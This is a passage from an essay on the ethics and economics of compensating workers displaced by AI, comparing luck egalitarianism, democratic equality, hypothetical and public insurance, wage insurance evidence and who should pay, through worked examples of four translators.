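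|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $60,000 | $30,000 | 50% |
| Ben | $100,000 | $30,000 | 30% |
| Carla | $30,000 | $24,000 | 80% |
| Dev | $30,000 | $24,000 | 80% |

The formula alone would give Carla and Dev $21,000 each, so the floor adds $3,000 to each payment. They receive the same amount although only Carla turned down a safer job. Ana receives more than Carla because she earned more, not because she had less warning. Setting these payments doesn't require asking any of them why they chose their occupations.

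None of the four regains their former income, because range constraints limit the spread of incomes without guaranteeing anyone a particular position within it. If 100 translators fall from $60,000 to $30,000 while 100 other workers rise from $30,000 to $60,000, the spread stays the same. Anderson says that egalitarians should in theory be neutral between policies that stop people in the middle from falling too far and policies that ensure others take their places. In practice, she finds the first kind easier to maintain because people will support insurance for their own position.

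Under democratic equality, these payments exist to keep society equal, not to compensate people for undeserved bad luck. This is true even of Ana's payment, which depends on her former pay. Carla does better than she would under the argument from choice, but Ana may do worse than she would under luck egalitarianism, which would ideally make up her whole loss.

The nurse would also have less to complain about than if her taxes restored all of Carla's income. Carla still loses a fifth of her pay and the work she loved, and the nurse has the same protection if she loses her own job.

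### Losses above the floor

A guaranteed minimum does not settle who should bear losses that leave people above it. Knight argues that the guarantees in Anderson's first paper would give people at best the status of the lower working class and would do nothing about inequality above that level. He quotes Thomas Nagel, who thinks differences between the lower and upper middle classes matter too, although the neediest come first. If $30,000 is enough to live as an equal, Ana's fall from $60,000 raises no further question of justice under Anderson's guarantees.

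Anderson's 2008 paper partly answers this objection, since insuring middle incomes would make up some of Ana's loss. Markovits responds that Anderson's reasons for protecting them are only indirect. Suppose two translators each earn $60,000, one translating contracts and the other instruction manuals. Software takes over manuals first, and the second translator's income falls to $45,000. Both can still live as equals, and the loss creates no stigma or class division, so Anderson has little reason to object. Markovits would object to the inequality itself. He thinks a state that enforces unequal incomes without a good moral reason treats the luckier citizen as more important.

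Anderson does not think such differences are arbitrary, because higher pay directs people to work that others want. That is a good reason to pay more for translating contracts than manuals from now on, but a weaker reason to make the second translator bear the whole cost of the change, especially if she could not have known which kind of work software would take over first.

Knight also objects that Anderson ignores choice when help is scarce. He thinks a patient who needs a new organ through bad luck should have priority over one who has ruined several by drinking. By the same reasoning, if a college had one retraining place left, it could go to Ana before someone who had already trained at public expense for three occupations that everyone expected to disappear. Democratic equality gives no obvious reason to prefer Ana.

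Anderson responds to worries about irresponsibility by arguing that the state should guarantee only certain goods, whatever caused their loss. A smoker gets treatment for lung cancer but no compensation for her fear of dying or the pleasures she has to give up, so she still has good reasons not to smoke. Likewise, a worker who knows she won't become destitute still has good reason to avoid an occupation if she expects its automation to cut her pay by a fifth or a half. These incentives make frequent abuse unlikely, but they don't determine who should get the last place at the college.

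### Combining a floor with responsibility

Knight and Markovits both defend moderate versions of luck egalitarianism that protect people from the worst results of their choices. Markovits would give even reckless people a decent minimum out of humanity, but not the equal share they could have had by choosing responsibly. Knight would give medical treatment to people harmed by their own negligence, then bill those who could afford it. Similarly, a government could support Carla while she retrained and recover part of the cost if she later earned a good salary.

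Anderson thinks a humanitarian minimum is too low, because a person can be at an employer's mercy long before she goes hungry. She also doubts that luck egalitarians can justify a higher one from their own principles. But people can hold more than one principle, so someone who wants responsibility to affect incomes can also adopt Anderson's floor. Her range constraints do not determine where each person's income falls between the limits, so one can add a rule that gives Ana more than Carla.

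Anderson would object that such a rule interferes with markets. *Individually Allocating Principles and Market Risks* argues that her objection applies only to the luck egalitarian principle, not to every rule that allocates money according to facts about individuals. It defends rules based on people's contributions, efforts and needs, which Rawls mentioned but never developed. A simple rule of this kind would pay people more the longer they had worked. It would give Ana, who translated for 22 years, much more than Carla, and officials would not have to ask what either had read. But it would also give Dev, who had no better option, as little as Carla.

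Markovits's own view is more favourable to Carla than most luck egalitarianism. He thinks people should usually bear the full cost of what they buy, but not always the full cost of choices that shape their lives, such as following a religion or choosing a job. If the state taxed a teacher on the million dollars she could earn as a lawyer, rather than on her actual salary, she might have no real choice but to practise law. Markovits concludes that justice must leave people some freedom to choose work without bearing its full cost to others. On this view, Carla's love of languages gives others a reason to bear part of the cost of her choice, although Markovits does not say how much.

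Markovits still disagrees with Anderson about whether the past should count. She asks what people need to live as equals from now on. He thinks that people see much of what happens to them as their own doing, and that it is insulting to ignore this when deciding what they are owed. He compares the floor to the rule that lets courts refuse to enforce outrageously one-sided contracts. That rule protects people from some of their agreements without implying that agreements in general do not matter.

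A view that combined the two might make Carla bear the $35,000 that her choice added to her expected loss, collected slowly enough to keep her income above Anderson's floor, while Ana bore little or nothing. Anderson would treat Carla and Ana alike. The combined view is fairer to the nurse, but it requires officials to determine which translators turned down a safer job. If that required a hearing for every displaced worker, even someone who agreed with Markovits about the past might prefer Anderson's rules.

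## Insurance against displacement, hypothetical and real

An insurer can charge translators more than nurses without asking why they chose their work. If Carla, a translator, had bought displacement insurance in 2025, her premium would have reflected the extra risk of her occupation, and the policy would have paid out when software replaced her. Nurses could not have objected, because Carla would have paid for her own protection.

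### How insurance turns brute luck into option luck

Dworkin imagined a disabling disease that strikes people at random after the age of forty, in a community where wealth is fairly distributed and everyone is still younger than that. Catching the disease is brute luck, since nobody can do anything to avoid it, but anyone can buy insurance at the market rate against being poor afterwards. If two people fall ill and only one has insurance, Dworkin would let the difference in their incomes stand.

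Suppose the policy costs $6,000. Someone who declines it can spend that money on a better car or a few years of music lessons, which the buyer has to give up. If the buyer then has to support the uninsured person too, she pays for his protection as well as her own.

This reasoning works only if the offer was fair. Someone has not chosen to bear the risk in Dworkin's sense if she couldn't afford the premium, or if her insurer quoted three times the usual price because of her family history.

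### Whether workers could have bought cover

None of the four workers had a fair offer of this kind. Equitable Growth, a research organization, calls American unemployment insurance temporary and partial wage replacement. The current standard is up to 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*), and the amount and duration vary by state. Workers do not choose how much coverage they have. If the insurance replaced half of Ana's $60,000 salary for 26 weeks, she would receive $15,000. If her income then stayed at $30,000 for the remaining sixteen years of her career, she would lose $480,000, which is 32 times what she received.

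Private insurance against automation is still mostly an idea. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed assets that pay out if machines take most jobs, which technology firms could buy for their employees and cities for their residents. He estimated that covering a 1% annual risk of losing a $30,000 job would cost about $300 a year. But that buys only one year's pay, and ten years' pay would cost $3,000 a year, a tenth of the worker's income. The assets would also pay nothing to a translator who lost her work while most other people kept theirs, which was the situation in late 2026.

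Workers can save instead, but saving is a poor substitute. To be sure of replacing a $60,000 loss, a worker has to put aside $60,000, even if she has only a one-in-ten chance of needing it. A large pool of people with the same risk could cover everyone for about $6,000 each. The saver keeps her money if she is never displaced, but a beginner like Carla would need years to save that much.

So Ana and Ben did not decline insurance, and their losses remain brute luck. Carla could have avoided most of her risk by becoming a nurse, but she never had the option of working as a translator and buying insurance at a fixed, affordable price. That makes it harder to justify leaving her with the whole loss.

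### Dworkin's hypothetical market

Where real insurance is missing, Dworkin asks what people would have bought on equal terms without knowing their own risk. The political theorist Tom Parr, who applied this test to automation in 2022, lists the conditions for a fair market. Everyone has the same amount to spend, so the rich can't buy better protection. Every insurer offers everyone the same policies on the same terms, in language they can understand. Each person knows the average chance of the misfortune but not her own, because otherwise people at high risk would buy most of the insurance and bankrupt the insurers. Buyers and insurers have nearly perfect information about what each policy costs and achieves.

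No government could work out what insurance each citizen would have bought. Dworkin mentions one solution, which is to give everyone the cover that the average person would have chosen and collect the premiums as taxes. An adventurous person then pays for protection she would have refused, and a cautious one gets less than she wanted. Parr accepts this as a drawback of the method, and notes that a government could instead give more weight to the preferences of cautious people.

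Carla may fare better under the test than under the argument from choice. If the loss is again $100,000 and the risks are 40% and 5%, insurers that set premiums by occupation would charge a translator $40,000 and a nurse $5,000 for full cover. Carla would end up $35,000 worse off than the nurse whether or not she lost her work. All-luck egalitarians reach the same figure, but they would pool the losses whatever people wanted. Dworkin would pool only as much as people would have paid to insure, and most people would probably have bought less than full cover.

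### What people would buy against automation

Parr begins by agreeing with Rawls that the state should rely only on reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept. Citizens disagree about whether paid work is part of a good life, and some would rather have more free time or look after their families. The state therefore may not create jobs on the grounds that working is better for people than not working.

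Rawls's principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible, and Parr thinks it gives too little guidance here. Suppose a government can afford either more retraining or higher benefits. Retraining gives people access to positions of responsibility, while benefits give them income, and Rawls does not say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Under hypothetical insurance, the choice depends on what people themselves would pay for.

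To use the test, Parr has to show that the risk of displacement is largely brute luck. Parr argues that automation mainly threatens people with low or medium skills, and that skills depend heavily on talent, family and schooling. The first claim looks dated, since the best-paid Americans are the most exposed to language models. But Parr's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even a highly skilled worker like Ana can have the bad luck that people stop paying for her skill.

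Since most people work mainly for money, Parr expects them to insure their incomes first, through unemployment benefits funded by income tax. But nearly everyone also values things about work that a benefit payment doesn't replace, such as practising a difficult skill, spending time with colleagues and earning customers' approval. Parr therefore thinks very many people would also buy retraining, along with economic policies that create jobs for those who complete it. The state could then promote employment because its citizens want it, without claiming employment is good for them.

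People could also insure against displacement by supporting a tax that slowed automation, which would make displacement less likely. Parr thinks few would choose this unless automation became far faster than it was in 2022, because they would have to give up cheaper goods and machines that take over unpleasant tasks. Suppose such a tax would prevent two people in a town of 100 from losing $60,000 each, but would cost every resident $2,000 in higher prices. Residents would pay $200,000 in total to prevent $120,000 of losses. They would do better to forgo the tax and compensate the two workers.

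The case for retraining is less certain than that for income support, because well-informed buyers would want retraining cover only if retraining worked for people like them. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, cite evidence that training and similar programmes help older workers less. They add that people who retrain need money to live on during the course and some idea of where future jobs will be. A 25-year-old might therefore buy retraining cover, while a 58-year-old might prefer a supplement if their new job paid less. Parr leaves it to empirical research to establish which programmes work.

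A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the average risk of displacement by AI, which buyers in the hypothetical market are supposed to know. People would buy very different amounts of cover against a 2% risk and a 30% risk. The test is therefore better at showing what kinds of protection people would want than how much.

Parr's 2025 book, *Empowering Workers in an Age of Automation*, also gives people's own values a central place. According to the Blog of the APA's *Justice in the Labor Market*, it argues that governments should aim, within limits, to give individuals equal bargaining power. If people judge that this would require too great a sacrifice, governments should instead protect them against the particular disadvantages of having less power. A translator with more bargaining power might have obtained a year's notice, or a share of what her agency saved by using software.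 But she would struggle to keep that power once customers could do without her, so displaced workers may depend more on protection against the disadvantages of lacking it.

### Fleurbaey's objection

Fleurbaey thinks we should judge a distribution by how people end up, not by the prospects they had beforehand. He imagines an observer who knows in advance who will lose. If a future loser declines insurance, the observer sees her acting against her own interests out of ignorance, and has no reason to let that decision determine what she gets. A government can't identify the losers in advance, but if it knows roughly how many there will be, it can judge the resulting inequality in the same way.

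He accepts insurance markets for replaceable property. If a thief takes $1,000, a $1,000 payout puts the owner back where she was. An injury is different because it may also make money less useful to the victim. A healthy person who foresees this may buy little insurance, preferring to have the money while she can enjoy it, and then end up injured and poor. Fleurbaey extends the objection to lost earning power, since people who become less productive have to give up more to earn the same pay. Ana is in that position, although her abilities have not changed.

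Fleurbaey is even more critical of hypothetical insurance. People who decline a real policy at least enjoy the money they save, sometimes for years, and he accepts that this can count in favour of respecting their decision. Hypothetical insurance provides no such savings. It would be hard to persuade Ana to bear half of her loss on the grounds that an average person would have bought only 50% cover in a hypothetical market.

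This is a good objection to using the test to limit what people receive. It is weaker against Parr, who uses hypothetical insurance to set a minimum that other values, such as self-respect, can justify raising.

Fleurbaey's own proposals don't settle the dispute about Carla. In one of his examples, with dollar figures added, everyone starts with $40,000. Half of them keep it safe and the other half invest it. Three quarters of the investors double their money, and the rest lose everything. Under the first of his two criteria, everyone's situation is judged by what a cautious person would have had, which is $40,000 whatever happens, so the unlucky investors get no compensation. Under the second, the investors pool their gains and losses, and each ends up with $60,000. Neither criterion requires a real or hypothetical insurance market, but the first leads roughly to Dworkin's result and the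 second to the all-luck egalitarian's.

### Why private insurers struggle to cover displacement

Suppose 1,000 workers each have an independent 10% risk of losing $60,000. Full cover costs $6,000 per worker, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. If they all buy it, the insurer collects $6 million and expects to pay out the same amount on about 100 claims. The number of claims will be between about 80 and 120 about 95% of the time.

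If the risk could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the right price could be anywhere from $1,200 to $18,000. An insurer that charges $6,000 when the risk is 30% collects $6 million and owes $18 million. If it charges $18,000 to be safe and the risk is 2%, its customers have paid fifteen times their expected loss. Real estimates vary almost as widely. The Institute for the Future noted that estimates of the share of American jobs that automation would take over in a decade ranged from 6% to 40%.

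Workers may also know more about their own jobs than insurers do. Suppose half of the 1,000 workers have a 2% risk and half have an 18% risk, and each knows her own risk. The average risk is still 10%, so the insurer charges $6,000. But workers in the safer half expect to lose only $1,200, so most of them won't buy. If only the riskier half remains, the insurer has to charge $10,800.

Even a known risk can be uninsurable if everyone's losses come at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that new software will displace all 1,000 workers together, and otherwise it will displace none of them. The insurer collects $6 million in premiums but owes $60 million if the workers are displaced. Insuring more translators only increases the possible loss. Insuring roofers and nurses as well would help, but less so if AI threatened many occupations together. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact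 on work* (2026) considers a future in which AI is a general substitute for human labour. In that case, an insurer could not protect itself by covering other occupations.

### What a public scheme can do

A government can require everyone to join, which keeps people with safer jobs in the pool. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* explains that social insurance usually needs a large majority of the workforce to take part, because otherwise the fund can't support the people who claim. A government can also borrow when many people lose their jobs at once, repay the debt over decades, and adjust contributions as it learns more about the risk.

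Unlike Dworkin's voluntary market, compulsory insurance does not turn brute luck into option luck. A worker who has to accept a standard policy hasn't declined a better one, so the government can't treat the policy's limits as her choice.

Wage contributions may also be too small if displacement becomes widespread. Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each, and anyone who loses her job receives $25,000 a year. If five lose their jobs, the other 95 pay about $1,300 each. If 40 lose their jobs, the other 60 pay about $16,700 each, a third of their income. At that point the government would need another source of money, such as a tax on the profits from AI.

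*Resilient by Design* proposes different support depending on how AI affects employment. If AI causes only short-lived unemployment, displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take worse-paid jobs. If job losses are large and persistent, the emphasis would shift to a guaranteed income. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who analyse how a range of AI scenarios would affect the US federal debt, also see particular value in policies that work across scenarios.

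It is not obvious that public insurance should single out AI. Parr sees no moral difference between losing a job to a machine and losing it in a recession or to foreign competition. Few people would choose a policy that replaced their salary only if they lost their job to software, and officials would have to determine the cause of every job loss. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026, would strengthen unemployment insurance generally, although its sponsors cite AI as a reason. Blake reports that it would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers, and allow benefits to last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes having unions run jobless benefits and retraining, which would also give more workers a reason to join a union.

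### Whether risky jobs already paid more

A critic might say that higher wages have already compensated workers in risky occupations. In 1776, Adam Smith observed that bricklayers, who could not work in a hard frost, earned more per day than people with steady jobs because their pay had to support them while they were idle. If translators earned extra for the risk of displacement, compensating them afterwards would pay them twice.

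But everybody knew about winter, and employers have to pay more for a risk only if workers know about it and can go elsewhere. Ana's customers had no reason in 2004 to pay extra for a danger that neither they nor she foresaw. In the German survey, workers in highly automatable occupations had similar beliefs about automation to other workers, so they were unlikely to demand higher pay for it. Dev may have understood his risk, but with only one offer he couldn't bargain. The workers who might have been paid extra for the risk are those like Carla, who knew about it and had an alternative.

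Pay figures alone cannot show whether workers in automatable occupations earned extra for the risk of displacement. Well-paid Americans are more exposed to language models than badly paid ones, but they are also better educated and would earn more anyway. The Swedish study of declining occupations cannot show this either, because it compared people who had similar pay at the start. A good test would compare people with the same skills in jobs that were equally attractive apart from a risk of displacement that the workers knew about.

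Even a fair wage premium would have done little for Carla. If translators have a 4% chance each year of losing $100,000, they should earn an extra $4,000 a year. Carla lost her work after about a year, so she would have received $4,000 towards a $100,000 loss, while a colleague who lasted twenty years would have received $80,000. The premium might be fair to translators as a group, but it could have protected Carla only if she had spent it on insurance, which nobody was selling.

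### Whether compensation discourages preparation

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1986 that people have less reason to prepare for changes in the law if the government compensates them for their losses. A company that expects compensation may build a factory even though it knows a new rule could soon close it. Kaplow pointed out that governments do not usually protect investors against market changes, and thought most legal changes should be treated the same way. If this reasoning applies to careers, compensating displaced workers will encourage people to enter shrinking occupations and stay in them too long.

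Insurance against displacement can create moral hazard, the tendency of people protected against a loss to take less care to avoid it. Suppose a worker has a 10% risk of losing $60,000, and a $2,000 evening course would halve that risk. Without insurance, the course reduces her expected loss by $3,000, so it is worth taking. If a public scheme covers 70% of any loss, the course saves her only $900, and she has a financial reason to skip it. But the course would save the scheme $2,100, so the scheme should pay for it. Moral hazard therefore gives insurers a reason to fund retraining before people lose their jobs as well as after.

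Compensation can weaken people's incentive to avoid a risk only if they know they face it, and most of the German workers underestimated how much of their work machines could do. Learning their scores made workers in the more automatable occupations somewhat more willing to retrain, even though Germany already had unemployment insurance. The survey did not test whether more generous benefits would have reduced that response, so Kaplow could still be right about workers who know their risk.

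Kaplow generally preferred private insurance to government relief, partly because insurers can limit coverage and charge more for greater risks. His preference is of little use when insurers can't price the risk, but a public scheme can copy some of their methods, such as making workers bear part of any loss.

Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets for displaced workers have failed in the past and could leave millions of people idle. Their argument concerns workers' incentives after they lose their jobs, whereas Kaplow's concerns their incentives to prepare beforehand. The worry matters less if AI leaves too few jobs for everyone, because many people would then be out of work with or without benefits.

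### Evidence on wage insurance

Workers receive wage insurance only once they have a new job, a condition meant to avoid keeping them idle. The economist Robert Litan has proposed it for American workers in general, and in *Wage insurance* (2016) he presented it as a potentially bipartisan way to help the middle class. According to Brookings (2016), payments would depend on how much income a worker had lost and would help keep people in the labour force. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) gives details and costs for a strategy to protect workers from disruption by AI. The affordability of any such scheme depends heavily on the number of claimants. At $15,000 a year each, a million claimants would cost $15 billion a year and five million would cost $75 billion.

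The best American evidence comes from a programme for people who lost their jobs because of international trade. It offered training and extended unemployment benefits to workers of any age. Those aged 50 or over could instead take a new job and receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Hyman and colleagues used records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before.

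Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work and could hide part of the effect. The researchers therefore made the same comparison among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected, and subtracted that difference. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. This effect disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. Workers just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 over the same period.

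The gains came mostly from returning to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no evidence of lower wages in workers' new jobs, although the subsidy could have encouraged people to settle for easy, badly paid ones. They estimate that the programme more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

These results are little evidence for or against Kaplow's argument, since the researchers studied what people did after losing their jobs. Two years of partial support at 50 would hardly have swayed a 30-year-old choosing an occupation. The programme was also small. If many applicants received subsidies, employers might offer lower wages, as Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns, and some of the money would then go to employers.

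Results from abroad are weaker. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the wage gap for two years but had only modest effects, partly because participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In the American programme, over 40% of the eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than that. A German scheme required workers to apply before starting a new job, and few took part. Hyman and colleagues suspect that these requirements explain much of the difference, so a scheme's rules may matter as much as how much it pays.

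Wage insurance would also help the four workers very unequally. Suppose a scheme paid half of the wage gap for two years, with no age limit or maximum payment. If Ana went from $60,000 to a job paying $30,000, she would receive $15,000 a year. If Carla went from $30,000 to a job paying $24,000, she would receive $3,000 a year, without having to answer questions about nursing. Dev would receive nothing until he found a job.

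## Who should pay when displacement was not foreseeable

Premise 2 is false for Ana, who had little reason in 2004 to expect that software would take over her work, so the argument from choice is no reason to leave her with the loss. That leaves open who should bear it instead. Ana still earns $30,000 a year less than she did, and most of the people who might make up the difference can say that they didn't foresee her displacement either.

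It seems fair to share the cost of displacement that workers could not have foreseen. If nobody could have known which occupations software would take over first, a translator who lost her work and an electrician who kept his differ mainly in luck. If a million displaced workers each lost $30,000 a year, the total would be $30 billion, or $200 a year for each of 150 million taxpayers.

### Hayek's objection to pooling

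The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), rejected compensating people for losses from unforeseeable changes. He argued that nobody can tell whether a change was unforeseeable for everyone. Markets also depend on people trying to anticipate changes, which they do because they lose money when they are wrong. Hayek thought this incentive would disappear if officials had to judge which wrong forecasts to excuse. If one translator distrusts the new software and spends her evenings training as a speech therapist, and a fund later covers the whole loss of a colleague who didn't prepare, fewer people will look ahead next time.

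Hayek also denied that the losers can complain of unfairness. Ana could buy cheap books and phone calls because earlier machines had replaced typesetters and switchboard operators. In his view, everyone's income is as high as it is only because countless other people put up with such disappointments, so it is fair for Ana to accept hers.

But the electrician, like Ana, has benefited from cheap books and phone calls. Suppose past automation is worth $3,000 a year to each of them. That may be a reason for both to contribute to the cost of progress, but it doesn't explain why Ana should lose ten times what she gained while the electrician loses nothing.

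Hayek also worried that politicians notice a threatened group more easily than the small benefits a change brings to everybody else, and so grant the group special privileges. This is a good reason not to ban translation software, since a ban would deprive every customer of cheaper translations, but a weaker reason not to pay Ana, since customers would still have them if she were paid.

### Pooling without judging foresight

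Hayek's point about knowledge is hard to answer if a fund pays only people who could not have foreseen their loss. Officials would have to decide whether a translator who started in 2012 had more reason than Ana to expect displacement. A universal scheme avoids this by paying every displaced worker based on her earnings before and after, whatever she expected.

Hayek accepted some schemes of this kind. Anderson quotes him as saying that the state could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing, and that the case for the state helping to organize comprehensive social insurance was "very strong". But his examples were sickness and accidents, and he did not think the state should protect anyone's position in the market.

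Anderson uses Hayek's reasoning against egalitarians who would adjust people's incomes according to how prudently they chose. Information about jobs and prices is scattered among millions of people, so no official can work out what each of them should have done, and there is no clear point at which a calculated guess becomes a lucky one. The argument from choice faces the same problem. An official who refuses Carla compensation because she should have foreseen her loss has to judge whether her mistake was excusable. Hayek's objection therefore supports paying neither Ana nor Carla, or paying both under the same rules, rather than paying only Ana.

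A universal scheme weakens the incentive to anticipate displacement, because it also pays people who could have foreseen it. But if it covers half of Ana's loss, she still loses $15,000 a year, which is reason enough to follow how the software is developing. Even a good forecast would be of limited use to her, since retraining would take years.

Hayek also argues that nobody acted unjustly when Ana lost her customers, so there is no injustice to correct. Anderson replies that the state can be responsible for correcting an outcome that nobody chose, if someone has a valid claim to the correction. The legal scholar Richard Epstein (2008), in *Decentralized Responses to Good Fortune and Bad Luck*, denies that Ana has such a claim, because he thinks bad luck alone gives nobody a right that the state should enforce. He would rely mainly on charity and private insurance. He adds that egalitarians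 will never agree about who should pay, who should receive and how much.

People also disagree about who should pay for courts and police, but that is no reason to do without them. Epstein himself accepts that private help may fail when a disaster hits a whole community at once, as rapid automation could. Anderson objects that charity makes poor people depend on the goodwill of particular rich people.

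### What workers were entitled to expect

Some philosophers think people's claims depend on their legitimate expectations, meaning those they were justified in relying on when they made their plans. For example, two coal miners might lose their jobs in 2026 because the government closes their mine to reduce emissions. One started in 1978, before governments had climate policies. The other started in 2016, just after governments adopted the Paris climate agreement. On this view, the first miner has the stronger claim, because the second should have expected the closure. Ana is like the first miner and Carla the second.

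The political theorist Fergus Green argues in *Legal Transitions without Legitimate Expectations* (2020) that governments should not rely on legitimate expectations when they decide whom to help after a change in the law. Laws change constantly, so even the first miner could hardly have expected the rules to stay the same for 48 years. Legitimate expectations also depend on what governments usually do. If a government announced that it would never compensate displaced workers, nobody could legitimately expect compensation, but the announcement wouldn't make the refusal fair.

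The date someone entered an industry is also a poor guide to how much he will lose. The first miner may be 66, with a pension and a paid-off house, while the second may be 28, with two children and no other employer nearby. A rule based on expectations would pay more to the older miner, who has less to lose. Its defenders could reply that expectations are only one consideration, and that the younger miner's claim rests on need or on having had no reasonable alternative. That seems right, but then expectations alone cannot settle who should receive help.

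Ana's case differs from both miners' because no government abolished translation. Hayek held that the law should protect people's expectation of keeping what they own, but not their expectation of what others will pay for it. To guarantee Ana 12 cents a word, the state would have to force someone to pay it. Kaplow, who thought governments should usually not compensate people for losses from either policy or market changes, would see little difference between her and the miners. But a government can create expectations by giving advice. If a ministry of education had told Ben that programming was a secure career, he would have a complaint against the ministry that Ana can't make against her customers.

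### Losing to fair competition

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason to doubt that the companies behind the software have wronged Ana, though she might think they have. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's loss, but Mill thought the losers had no right to protection unless the winner had used force, fraud or treachery. By this standard, a company whose software translates more cheaply than Ana owes her no more than a younger translator who won her clients would.

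In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill wrote that legislators could have no more legitimate concern than the workers whom improvements put out of work, "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". He also thought that governments should slow the spread of machinery if it seriously reduced the funds available for employing people. He could consistently hold that a competitor who has done nothing wrong owes no damages and that the public, which benefits from the machinery, should look after those who lose by it.

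However, some of the competition may have been unfair. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes lawsuits by artists and authors who allege that companies trained AI on their work without permission, although in one of these cases an American court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use. If a developer trained its software on Ana's translations, she may have a claim to payment for them. But that claim would depend on whether the developer used her work, not on whether she lost her job, so a translator who kept her job could have the same claim.

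### Comparing the possible payers

Suppose an agency replaces Ana and nine colleagues with software. Each earned $60,000 and now earns $30,000 elsewhere, so together they lose $300,000 a year. The software costs $100,000, so the agency saves $500,000. Competition forces it to pass $440,000 on to customers through lower prices, and it keeps the other $60,000. The developer makes a $40,000 profit on the software.

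Leaving the loss with the translators is the simplest arrangement because it requires no tax or officials. It also gives them a strong incentive to find better work quickly. One could defend it on the principle that whoever suffers a loss should bear it unless somebody did wrong. But the others gain $540,000, so they could compensate the translators in full and still be better off. The translators are the only people in the example who gain nothing, and they are also the least able to afford the cost.

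If whoever causes a loss should pay for it, the agency is the obvious candidate, because its managers decided to replace the translators. They also knew about the decision first. Anderson points out that employers who have to pay for workplace accidents have a reason to make the work safer. An agency that had to pay for displacement would have a reason to give translators early notice or retrain them. The economist Raghuram Rajan argues in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026) that governments will need companies' help, since companies know best which new opportunities their employees could train for.

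However, if the agency had kept its translators, a cheaper rival might have put it out of business, and Ana would have lost her job anyway. Charging for dismissals would also penalize firms that had employed people, while a new firm that used software from the start would pay nothing. And if dismissing a translator cost $30,000, agencies would hesitate to hire one.

The developer made the displacement possible and profits from it. But it may never have heard of the agency, and the same software may help other translators earn more. The developer's $40,000 profit would cover less than a seventh of the $300,000 loss. If it had to pay the whole amount, it would have to raise its price, and the agency and its customers would bear much of the cost. Faivre and Cen likewise warn that the company that pays a tax on AI does not always bear the cost.

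The customers gained most, so if everyone who gained shared the translators' loss in proportion to their gains, customers would pay about $244,000, the agency $33,000 and the developer $22,000. This is appealing if people who profit from a change should compensate those who lose by it. But the customers include both a large law firm and a refugee who can finally afford to have her documents translated, and a tax on translations would raise the price for both. Tracing thousands of people who had each saved a few dollars would also be expensive.

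Public funding has the advantage of spreading the cost. Losing $30,000 a year can force someone out of her home, while an extra $200 in tax rarely does. A public scheme also doesn't have to establish what caused each loss. The main objection is that taxpayers who gained nothing from cheaper translations would have to contribute while the agency and the developer kept their profits.

A government can meet much of this objection by paying Ana from public funds as soon as she loses her work, then recovering the money through taxes on the people and companies that gained most. She would not have to prove which company displaced her, or hope that it was still in business.

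### Developers who predicted displacement

Developers' forecasts may give another reason to tax them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) quotes a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that displacement by AI will be "unusually painful" and "much faster" than earlier shocks. If developers could foresee this displacement and Ana could not, it may seem that developers should pay more of the cost.

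Foresight alone does not make anyone liable, though. An economist who published the same prediction would owe Ana nothing, and a baker who opens next to another bakery owes it nothing, even though he knows he will take some of its customers. Foresight matters more when someone can also reduce the harm. A developer that expects its product to displace thousands of people can set money aside for them and tell the government what it knows about the timing. It also can't object to paying on the grounds that the cost was unexpected.

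A developer should not owe more because it warned people. If it did, companies would keep their forecasts to themselves, just as workers would avoid the news if compensation depended on not having read it. It would be fairer to base the charge on what a developer in that position should have foreseen, so that keeping quiet would not reduce what it owes.

Public warnings also make premise 2 easier to defend for workers who choose an occupation afterwards. Developers could therefore weaken people's claims by announcing that they were about to displace them. A factory owner cannot escape paying for pollution by announcing it a year in advance. Displacement through fair competition is not a wrong like pollution, but developers should still not be able to rely heavily on their own warnings, especially if these did not say which occupations would be affected or when.

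### Why firms may automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a reason for taxing automation that does not depend on fault. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves money, but she then has less to spend, so the firms she buys from lose revenue. The firm that replaced her keeps the whole saving and bears only a small part of the lost revenue, so it may automate her job even if firms as a group end up worse off.

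In their model, replacing one worker reduces spending on the industry's products by λ(1 − η)*w*, where *w* is her wage, η is the share of it that she recovers through a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend in the industry. Each of *N* identical firms bears 1/*N* of the reduction.

With a wage of $50,000 and the paper's illustrative values of 0.5 for λ and 0.3 for η, the worker loses $35,000 of income and spends $17,500 less in the industry. If there are ten firms, each loses $1,750 in revenue. Suppose AI can do her work for $15,000 and reorganizing the job around it costs another $25,000. The firm that replaces her saves $10,000 and loses $1,750 in revenue, so it gains $8,250. The other nine firms lose $15,750 between them. The ten firms together are $7,500 worse off, and the worker has lost $35,000 as well.

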